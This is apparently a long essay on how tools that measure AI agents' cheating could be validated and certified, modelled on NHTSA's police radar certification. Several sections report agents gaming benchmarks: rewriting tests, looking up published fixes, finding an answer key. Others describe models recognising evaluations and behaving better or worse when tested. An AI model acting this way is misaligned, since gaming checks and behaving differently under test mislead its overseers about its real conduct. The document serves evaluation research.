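Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They assess a test's construct validity, which is how well its scores support claims about what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to benchmarks for language models. From 46,114 conference papers, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts then reviewed those papers.

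Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, such as that of "harmlessness", were often contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

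On 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, though better agreement seems unlikely to make the overall results good.

Researchers can also test validity by checking whether instruments that supposedly measure the same thing agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. When the researchers separated AI-graded benchmarks from all others, sharing that scoring method predicted similar rankings much better than sharing a subject did. One popular measure of social bias tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

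If two radar units ranked the same cars in different orders, at least one would be faulty. Desai and colleagues do not draw that conclusion about the safety benchmarks, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not vary together. They also left out multi-step tasks, so their results may not apply to agents. Still, a certification body could not assume that two tools with "cheating" in their names measure the same quantity.

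### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks for two properties in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark has task validity if an agent succeeds exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a positive score means that the agent really did succeed. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in their reporting.

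Some of the flaws were large. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the agents' rate of correct answers by 31 percentage points because its automatic tests were not thorough enough. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. The airline section of τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and it counted an empty response as a correct refusal. An agent that always returned nothing therefore scored 38%, higher than one built on GPT-4o.

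That empty agent is a good reference case because everybody knows it has no skill at handling airline bookings. Any substantial score for it means the test is faulty. Running the test on it is like pointing a radar unit at an empty road to check that the display stays blank.

A laboratory could build similar references for the example tool from three short scripts: one that does nothing, one that repairs the program honestly, and one that rewrites the checks. If the laboratory ran the cheating script 20 times and the other two a total of 480 times, the correct result would be exactly 4%. This test is about as close as AI evaluation gets to the radar simulator, and it checks the logging as well as the grader. It is just as artificial, though, because a script cheats only in ways its programmer thought of, and its log has none of the false starts and explanations that make a real agent's log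 hard to judge.

### Recorded runs with human labels

Real runs avoid that problem, but someone has to decide what each one shows. Several people can label the same recorded runs, and the laboratory can then measure how often the grader disagrees with their labels. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific methods, validated an AI auditor against human judgement before using it to inspect every run for gaming of the evaluation.

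The labels also contain errors. Suppose three people label each run and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. With five people the figure falls to 0.9%, which is still too high for checking the grader of a tool that reports cheating rates as low as 0.8%. People also tend to find the same runs confusing, so their mistakes are less independent and the majority is less reliable than this calculation suggests.

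Government AI safety institutes had related difficulties in a joint exercise on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotators who could consult the verdicts of two AI graders when judging whether agents had behaved safely. This probably saved time, but it may have drawn the annotators towards the graders' answers and made the graders look more accurate than they were. Labellers who prepare a reference case should work without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's.

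The exercise's disagreement rate between people and graders also excluded runs that the human annotators could not classify. This was reasonable, because the graders had no such category to choose, but it removed some of the hardest cases. A follow-up by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) noted that human and automated evaluation may differ because opinions differ on a task and its context. More labellers would not settle such disagreements, but the laboratory could report the grader's accuracy separately for runs on which the labellers agreed and runs on which they split.

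Recorded runs test only the grader, however good the labels are. They cannot show whether the tasks gave the agent a fair opportunity to cheat, or whether the harness failed to record something.

### Frozen models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so a laboratory can keep an exact copy indefinitely. If the example tool reports a cheating rate of 4% for that copy in March and 9% in June, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the tool or its settings must have changed.

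The frozen model has no predetermined true cheating rate, but laboratories could measure it many times and agree on a value. The kilogram was also set by agreement until 2019, as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. An agreed reference value is useful even when it isn't based on anything more fundamental. But the cylinder's mass barely depended on who weighed it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, the software running it, the randomness of its sampling and how much text it may produce. The reference would have to include all of these settings as well as the model's parameters.

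Frozen models also become outdated. A newer agent may cheat in ways the old model never attempts, and a grader that has always judged the old model correctly may miss them. Replacing the reference model every year or so would help, provided that laboratories measured the old and new models side by side to keep the results comparable.

### Models trained to misbehave

A laboratory could instead train a model to cheat on demand, for example whenever a certain word appears in its instructions. If the word is put into 20 of 500 runs, the reading should be 4%. Unlike a script, the model would work through each task and write its own explanations, so the grader would get logs closer to real ones.

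It is hard to make sure that the model cheats in those 20 runs and no others. The study *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports in its title that the effects of training on mild cheating spread beyond the training examples. A reference model might therefore sometimes cheat without the word, which would make its true rate unknown. People would have to read the logs to find that rate, which would bring back the errors in human labels.

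Trained cheating may also be easier to spot than cheating that a capable model developed on its own. A tool that misses trained cheating has clearly failed, but one that catches it has passed only for that form of cheating. A certification body would still want labelled runs from ordinary models, just as NHTSA kept the field test alongside the simulator.

### When laboratories compare results

Without a chain of calibrations, laboratories can at least measure the same thing separately and see whether their results agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first attempt in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions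 have no answer.

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The initial gap of 6.5 points between Singapore and the United States was 13 times the American institute's stated uncertainty of half a point, which could not have covered a difference in method. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and how much text it let the model produce. Before the correction, Singapore's result put the model's error rate at 10.1%, about 2.7 times the corrected rate of 3.8%. A similar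 fault in a tool that measures rare behaviour could easily change the verdict on a model.

The spread on SQuAD2.0 arose instead because the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team also spent extra time optimising its instructions and had the model reason before answering. Each score described the model under different conditions, so none was necessarily wrong, and further debugging would not have made them agree. The network suggested settling methods before testing and reporting the range of results across such choices.

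Mathematics problems have answer keys, so the institutes could work out which result was faulty. If they had disagreed about a cheating rate, they might have read the transcripts and ended up only disputing what counts as cheating.

The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested agents, after the second had concentrated on evaluation in different languages. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as graders. Singapore ran the main tests centrally and gave the other participants an annotation guide. The organisers wrote the agents' simulated software tools by hand because some of the original datasets had simulated them with a language model, whose output varied from run to run.

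Holding so much constant made it easier to compare languages and graders, but it meant that the main tests could not show how much results would differ between laboratories that each set up the evaluation from a written description. UK AISI reports that the highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Those figures depended partly on the scoring rules. In some tasks, an agent could do harm by accident, for instance by posting a file that contained a password. It failed these tasks if it did something harmful, but also if it refused outright or could not operate the software, so an incompetent agent could get a poor safety score without endangering anyone.

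Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence than traceability because the laboratories can all make the same mistake. Three laboratories that used the same AI grader would all repeat its false alarms. This is a practical concern because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with AI graders tend to rank models alike. Participants should probably use graders from different developers, or have people re-read a sample of the runs.

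Comparing laboratories' results is more conclusive when they disagree. Before adopting a specification, a certification body could send it, with a frozen model, to two laboratories that did not help write it. If each completed 500 independent runs and the true cheating rate was 4%, chance alone would rarely separate their results by more than about 2.5 percentage points. A larger gap would probably mean that the specification had left something important undefined, and the body would have to tighten the requirement or drop it, as NHTSA did with the 500-foot test.

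## Testing under difficult conditions

A radar unit that reads correctly on a bench can still fail in a freezing patrol car with the heater fan running and the driver talking on the radio. NHTSA's 2016 specification therefore requires testing each unit under harsh conditions that simulate those found in or near a patrol car.

| Condition | Range in the test | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −30°C and 60°C | A car parked outside in winter or summer |
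| Humidity | 90% at 37°C for at least eight hours | Hot, damp weather |
| Supply voltage | 13.6 volts, falling by about 0.2 volts a second | A weak battery |
| Pulses on the power line | 200 to 10,000 a second | The alternator |
| Sawtooth wave on the power line | 200 to 10,000 hertz | Ignition, heater fan and wipers |
| Radio transmitters in the car | Police and CB radios | The officer's own radios |
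| Radio transmitter in a passing car | Within 10 feet | Another patrol car |

For the cold test, the engineer puts the unit in a chamber, switched off, and leaves it for 30 minutes after it has reached −30°C. The engineer then moves it to the anechoic chamber, switches it on and waits two minutes. Within 15 minutes of operation, the unit must read a tuning fork to within 1 mph, transmit inside its permitted band and keep its output power steady. The unit is already warming up during these checks, so they show more about how it works after being stored in the cold than about how it works during a whole shift in the cold.

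The temperatures in the table are minimum requirements. If a manufacturer states that a unit works at −40°C, the laboratory tests it at −40°C.

One of the radio tests takes place in a real patrol car with its engine at a fast idle. The engineer waits until the radar has just picked up a distant car doing 50 mph, then presses the radio's talk switch and plays a slide whistle into the microphone, sweeping the pitch from 500 to 3,000 hertz and back. If those frequencies leaked into its circuits, a K-band unit would register them as speeds of about 7 to 42 mph.

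### The alternator test in full

An alternator, which charges a car's battery, can leave small electrical pulses on the power line. The test for them has six steps:

1. The engineer connects the unit to the simulator and a pulse generator to the unit's power line.
2. With the unit in stationary mode, the engineer finds the weakest signal at which it displays a simulated 50 mph car, then doubles the signal's power.
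3. The engineer changes the simulated speed to 40 mph and adds pulses of 1 volt, or 7.5% of the supply voltage if that is lower. Each pulse lasts 10 to 20 millionths of a second.
4. The engineer slowly raises the pulse rate from 200 to 10,000 a second and lowers it again, keeping the voltage constant.
5. If the unit has a moving mode, the engineer repeats the sweep with a simulated patrol speed of 50 mph and a target speed of 60 mph.
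6. The engineer fixes the rate at 1,500 and then 3,100 pulses a second, and each time raises the pulse voltage from zero to its maximum and back.

The unit passes if it never displays an erroneous reading. It may go blank.

For a K-band unit, the sweep covers the frequencies that cars at about 3 to 139 mph would produce, so the pulses could register as traffic at many points. The second step makes the test harder by keeping the simulated car's signal weak. Almost any unit could probably reject the pulses if it were receiving a strong signal, such as one from a truck that filled its beam.

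### Standard and stress conditions

Unless a test requires other conditions, the laboratory tests devices at 20 to 30°C and 10 to 85% humidity, and supplies 13.6 volts to units that run on a car's supply. These conditions make readings comparable. Differences within the permitted ranges hardly matter, so laboratories at 22°C and 28°C should get the same result.

The stress tests check whether the unit avoids false readings in harsher conditions. After heat, cold or damp, it must still read the tuning fork, but during radio or electrical interference it may stop giving readings. This seems sensible, since an officer can wait for a radio call to end but has to use the unit all winter. The laboratory applies most of the stresses separately, so a unit could pass every test and still fail when exposed to cold and interference together.

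In the bench tests, the simulated car's speed stays fixed, so if the reading changes when pulses are added to the power line, the radar unit is in error. In AI evaluation, the same condition can often affect both the tool and the agent, so a change in the result may not be the tool's error. A shorter time limit might lead an agent to cheat more, and a tool that then reports a higher rate of cheating is working correctly. But if the limit cuts off the log before the agent cheats, a tool that records the run as honest is wrong.

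A specification should fix and publish any condition that changes the agent's behaviour. It should also require stress tests under conditions that ought not to change the tool's verdict on a given run.

### The wording of the task

Adding one sentence to the instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five automatic tests. One of the five contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution had to fail it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never cheated. When the researchers later added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs.

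The two Claude models account for 80 of those runs, and the other 200 came from models that had cheated before. Even if those 200 runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would still be a very large drop. Other changes in wording had much less effect. After the researchers corrected for running several tests, threats of shutdown and criticism for past failures had no statistically significant effect, and neither did a note that a human auditor would review every file change.

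*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a much smaller effect from a warning. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the share of runs in which agents used the shortcuts by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 took the shortcuts most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so least often, in 20.8%.

The difference may come from the original instructions. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification but also told them that passing all the tests was the condition for acceptance, and the extra sentence resolved that conflict. The instructions in *BAITBENCH* may have been less confusing to begin with. Gabor and colleagues also found that two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5, cheated more on ambiguous problems. A listing for a tool that measures cheating would therefore have to include the exact text of its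 tasks, because even a well-meant clarification could change what the tool measures.

### Sampling and server load

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

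Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

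The cause was the number of other requests the server was handling. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a total. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number may give 0, while subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. Occasionally this changes which token scores highest.

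Other people's requests can interfere with a model's answers, much as the radio in a passing patrol car can interfere with a radar reading. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size, the number of requests processed together, no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

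A cheating rate from 500 runs already averages over chance variation, so server load would shift it only if a busy server made the agent systematically more or less likely to cheat. Load is a more serious problem when a developer disputes a particular run, because that run may be impossible to reproduce. An outside evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's servers usually cannot control the load. Keeping the full log of every run is an easier remedy than trying to make each run repeatable.

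### Memory, time and network access

Agents run programs, so their results also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 2026 experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six settings for computing resources. The strictest gave each task exactly the resources the benchmark recommended and stopped any task as soon as it exceeded them, while the loosest set no limit.

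| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within noise |
| None | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let agents solve tasks in ways that had previously been impossible, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to set a guaranteed minimum and a higher cut-off for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The standard condition is then a range within which resources hardly affect scores, much like the 20 to 30°C band for radar.

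Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in May, and success rates rose most on tasks that models had previously failed because of mismatched resources, outdated components or faulty instructions. For version 4.0, it adopted Anthropic's method and allowed eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes still does.

These adjustments are for success rates, so a tool that measures cheating would need its own. An agent might succeed equally often with one hour or two but cheat more when it had only one. Crashes would also distort a low cheating rate more. If 5.8% of runs crashed, the example tool would lose 29 of its 500 runs, more than the 20 it marked as cheating.

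Whether an agent can cheat may depend on its network access. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs, the model had looked up the published fix. When Cursor hid the code's later history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A tool that measured cheating without network access would miss this behaviour, however accurate its grader was.

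Small mismatches between parts of a tool can also destroy results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave agents a different version of a program from the one the grader used, so the grader crashed in 13 runs after an agent rebuilt a component.

### The choice of harness

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters, partly because they measure different things. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, most of which could have been due to chance, although one harness could use up to 40 times as much text per solved task as another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, found a modest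 effect on quality and a large one on running time.

Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of changing the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing it moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 27 percentage points, or four tasks out of 15. Repeating one of the other tests with nothing changed moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by two tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* used 642 tasks, three models and three harnesses. Most of the variation in whether a run succeeded came from the tasks and from chance. The choice of model explained only 2.7% of it, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%, about a ninth as much. Even so, one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one harness than with the other two. A harness can change the ranking of models if it suits some better than others, but not if it lowers every model's score equally.

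Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far more testing can solve this problem. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks from the same benchmark, the highest reliability it can reach is:

highest reliability = M ÷ (M + H ÷ n)

However many tasks are added, the reliability of a ranking of models cannot exceed M / (M + H/n), where M is the variance between models, H is the variance that arises because some models suit particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and H are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. Across the benchmarks studied, the reliability of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. When each combination of model and harness was ranked as a single system, reliability was at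 least 0.935.

A certification body could therefore list a tool that measures cheating for use with the harness it comes with, and describe the result as the tested model's cheating rate in that harness. A claim about the model in general would require testing it in several harnesses. Almost all of the evidence on harness effects concerns task success, though, and a harness might affect cheating more or less than success.

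### Conditions for the example tool

The following table sketches what a specification for the example tool might require. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Standard setting | Stress range | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three times the task's stated need | From the stated need to no limit | No wrong verdicts |
| Time limit | One hour | Ten minutes to eight hours | No wrong verdicts, and a warning on every run cut short |
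| Lost connections | None | Up to 20% of the agent's commands fail | No wrong verdicts, and no result for at most 5% of runs |
| Load on the AI grader | One log at a time | Up to 200 logs at once | Same verdict on at least 99% of recorded runs |
| Wording of the tasks | The listed text | Five paraphrases | None, but the listing gives the range of rates |
| Harness | The listed one | Two others | None, but the listing gives the range of rates |

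The tests for memory, time and connections would use scripted agents that either repair the program honestly or rewrite the checks. Unlike a real model, a script does not change its plan when memory is short, so it serves the same purpose as the simulated car in the alternator test. For the wording and harness tests, the laboratory would use a frozen model. Changing the wording or harness may change the behaviour of the model itself, so those rows have no pass rule.

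For the connection test, the laboratory might run the honest and cheating scripts in random order while the harness gradually raises the share of commands it drops from zero to 20%, then lowers it. The laboratory would keep its own record of which commands took effect, because a cheating script might lose its connection before it rewrites the checks. The specification would have to state whether a failed attempt counts as cheating. The tool would fail if it gave a wrong verdict on any run or no result on more than 5% of runs.

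The engineer in the alternator test uses a weak signal, but a script that openly rewrites the checks leaves a very strong one. The laboratory should therefore add subtler scripts, such as one that changes a single expected value among hundreds of routine edits. Otherwise the tool might pass under stress only because the cheating was obvious.

### When the model recognises the test

A driver who notices a patrol car and slows to 50 mph is really doing 50 mph, so the radar's reading is correct. But evaluators use a cheating rate to predict what an agent will do when nobody is testing it. If the agent behaves well only in tests, the tool can measure its behaviour there accurately and still lead evaluators to a wrong prediction.

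A closer comparison would be a highway engineer who parked a marked patrol car beside a road to find out how fast people usually drive. Drivers would slow down when they saw the car, so the survey would be wrong even with an accurate radar, and recalibrating the radar wouldn't help. The radar specification has no test for this because a speeding ticket concerns only how fast the driver was going when the radar measured them.

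Models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may well do better.

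A model that can answer that question when asked may not think of it during a task, so the researchers treat their scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the material. Every model tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

Other researchers look for unprompted mentions of a test in what models write. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% of records for Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases when the model gave a single answer and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning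 Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. If suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39% if suspicion arose in a fifth of cases, and 24% if it arose in all of them. But suspicion may not have been the cause, since the more obviously dangerous tasks might have both aroused suspicion and been easier to refuse. In one case the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then carried out the risky instruction anyway.

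Experiments that directly change whether a model recognises a test are better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier researchers changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Others altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of tests, and the effects differed between models in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. On this evidence, recognition can change behaviour, but nobody can assume the size of the effect for a particular model and task.

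A model that recognises a test might cheat less because it expects someone to check, or more because nothing in a simulation seems to matter. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had found the answer key. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that some coding models realised they were in an isolated benchmark and went on cheating. A test that such models recognise could overstate how often they cheat when working for real customers.

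Evaluators have several partial remedies:

- They can report how recognisable a test is alongside its result, as Li and colleagues recommend.
- They can build tests from real conversations by having the target model rewrite the last few replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style survived even when the new model rewrote nine messages.
- They can suppress recognition inside the model. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.
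- They can decline to give a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who would not issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

The last remedy is closest to a blank display, but the evaluator chose it by judgement rather than by following a rule. A certification body could write a rule, for example that a tool must give no result if the target model can tell the tool's runs from real use with an AUROC above 0.9. Under such a rule, the tool might soon have nothing to report on the most capable models. For now, it seems more practical to require the tool to publish the AUROC and describe its result as behaviour under test.

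A laboratory can at least check whether a tool detects when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers have trained a model to do this, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A laboratory could use such a model as a reference case. If a tool's maker claimed that it predicts cheating in ordinary use, the tool would fail if it reported only the model's behaviour under test.

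### An open-ended list

Nobody can list every condition that might affect an AI agent. A specification that covered only memory, time and wording would miss the influence of other agents. The example tool tests one agent at a time, but customers may run hundreds together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating arises and spreads in groups, some of which included planted teammates.

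The radar list was incomplete too. It probably grew partly from experience, since the 2016 specification calls for particular attention to interference at exactly 15.75 kilohertz when testing Ka-band units. NHTSA relied on operator training to cover much of what the list missed. The model course it described in 1982 gave officers 24 hours of classroom teaching and at least 16 hours of supervised practice. An officer can see a truck blocking the view or hear interference in the unit's audio signal. Someone reading a cheating rate has no comparable way to notice that something unusual affected the runs.

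A certificate can still be accurate if it is limited to the conditions that the laboratory tested. The certification body should set a minimum range, as NHTSA did with −30°C and 60°C, because a vendor could otherwise choose a narrow range in which its tool performs well. Such a certificate would support comparisons between two models given the same test under the same conditions.

Testing under difficult conditions would predict ordinary use much less well for AI evaluation tools than for radar units. A radar unit that works at −30°C and at 60°C will very probably work at 10°C, and a police officer can check the temperature with a thermometer. Results for two wordings of a task don't support a similar prediction about a third, because a single sentence can take a model's cheating rate from 86% to zero. A customer also has no comparable way to measure whether its own instructions are close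 enough to the tested ones. It would have to run the tool on its own tasks, and the certificate would then cover the harness and grader but not the resulting rate.

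## Who tests, who decides and what the list says

NHTSA wrote the radar specification and kept the list but did no testing. Manufacturers hired laboratories to test their devices and sent NHTSA the results. The agency's 2016 administrative guide sets out the procedure in eight steps, and a certification body for AI evaluation tools could copy most of them.

### From application to listing

Under NHTSA's guide, a manufacturer first gave notice that it intended to test a device. If the device was a changed version of a listed one, the notice had to describe the changes. NHTSA's program manager acknowledged the notice and opened a file. The manufacturer then sent one production unit to a laboratory, with its manual and accessories, and gave NHTSA the unit's serial number and its date and place of manufacture.

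The laboratory ran every test in the specification and gave the results to the manufacturer. It could subcontract some of the work, and the manufacturer could divide the tests among several laboratories. In that case the manufacturer kept a signed record of where the unit had been. Each laboratory had to supply evidence that its equipment was calibrated.

The manufacturer submitted a three-ring binder containing the test form and manual, the results, and proof of the laboratories' qualifications. NHTSA returned incomplete binders and passed complete ones to a technical advisor, an independent expert whom the agency chose and paid. The advisor could have no direct contact with the manufacturer from the notice of intent until the end of the review, and could not consult for any manufacturer before or after the decision.

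The advisor could question the laboratories and had to report each concern and how it was resolved. The advisor then recommended approval or rejection in the report, and NHTSA made the final decision. NHTSA could require tests on a second unit if the advisor recommended them, and the device was rejected if that unit failed. A manufacturer whose device did not qualify received the reasons in writing.

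### Weak points in the procedure

Testing one unit shows almost nothing about how much units vary. If 10% of a model's units were faulty, a randomly chosen one would still pass 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% were faulty, a laboratory would have to test 29 units and find no faults. NIST has estimated that more than 150,000 radar units are in use in the United States. The manufacturer also picked the unit that was tested, so the choice was not random.

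A certification body for software can solve most of this problem cheaply by publishing a hash of the tested files with the listing. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, so users can check that their copy is identical to the one the laboratory tested. The method fails for any part that runs on another company's servers, such as a commercial AI model acting as the grader.

Letting manufacturers choose the laboratory seems a more serious weakness, because a laboratory that often failed devices might lose customers to a more lenient one. In practice, radar manufacturers had few laboratories to choose from. When the IACP stopped overseeing the tests in October 2015, its staff referred manufacturers to two facilities, the Institute of Police Technology and Management in Florida and San Diego State University.

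A manufacturer might also try several laboratories and submit only the best result. That would help little with a radar unit on a simulator, because a unit that reads 3 mph high will do so in every laboratory. Tests of AI graders are much noisier. Suppose a specification requires a false-alarm rate below 1%, and a grader passes if it raises no false alarms in 300 honest runs. A grader with a rate of exactly 1% would pass about 5% of the time. If its maker tried five laboratories, each using different runs, the grader would pass at least once about 22% of the time.

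The notice of intent gave some protection, since NHTSA knew about a test before anyone knew the result. But a manufacturer whose device failed could presumably abandon the application. For evaluation tools, it would be safer to have the laboratory send every result, including failures, straight to the certification body.

The technical advisor reviewed documents and did not have to see the device. The advisor could catch a missing test, a reading outside the tolerance or a laboratory without proof of calibration, but would probably not notice if a laboratory had set up the simulator wrongly and recorded plausible numbers. NHTSA asked for original signatures, preferably in blue ink, which protects against forged paperwork but not bad measurements.

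NHTSA therefore protected the advisor from the manufacturer's influence much more carefully than it protected the laboratory, although the laboratory had more opportunity to get the answer wrong. A reviewer of evaluation tools could reduce this risk without a site visit by rerunning the grader on 50 of the runs recorded in the laboratory's files and comparing the verdicts. A radar reviewer would have needed the device and a simulator to make the same check.

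### What an entry contains

NHTSA's *Conforming Product List (CPL)* (2025) lists 23 radar models and 21 lidar models still in production, followed by discontinued models. A radar entry gives the manufacturer, the model, the frequency band and whether the device works in stationary mode, moving mode or both. The entry for the MPH Industries Ranger EZ, for example, gives "K" for the band and "S/M" for stationary and moving modes. A lidar entry gives only the manufacturer and model, sometimes with a footnote about an approved variant.

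The entries omit the laboratory, the test date, the software version, the measured errors and the edition of the specification. According to the heading of the radar table, all 23 models meet the 2016 specification, but according to the introduction, each model met the specification in force when NHTSA first listed it. NHTSA's *Conforming Product List (CPL)* (2015) already included 20 of the 23 models, and it refers to a specification from June 2004. The 2016 guide let those approvals stand without new tests.

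NHTSA's *Conforming Product List (CPL)* (2022) has the same 23 radar models as the 2025 edition. In the almost three years between them, NHTSA approved upgraded versions of some models but added no new ones. A list of AI evaluation tools that changed this slowly would soon be useless.

A note under the radar table says that some models have features outside the minimum specification and that nobody has tested these features for the list. Apart from one footnote, the list does not identify them, so a buyer would have to compare a device's manual with the specification to find out which features had passed a test.

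The exception is the Ranger EZ, whose directional feature distinguishes approaching vehicles from receding ones. According to the footnote, the laboratory did not test this feature because its equipment was incompatible with the Ranger's radar technology. The 2015 list had the same footnote, but it also marked the Ranger EZ with a dot in a column for devices that can discriminate direction. The dot can only have meant that the device had the feature, since the laboratory had not checked that it worked. NHTSA had dropped the column by 2022, but the footnote was still on the list in 2025.

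There is a reasonable case for listing the Ranger EZ, because it passed the other tests and leaving it out would have penalised the manufacturer for the laboratory's limitation. But an officer at the roadside does not have the footnote to hand, and a fault in the directional feature could lead them to attribute a speed to a vehicle going the other way. A stricter body might have listed the device only with that feature switched off.

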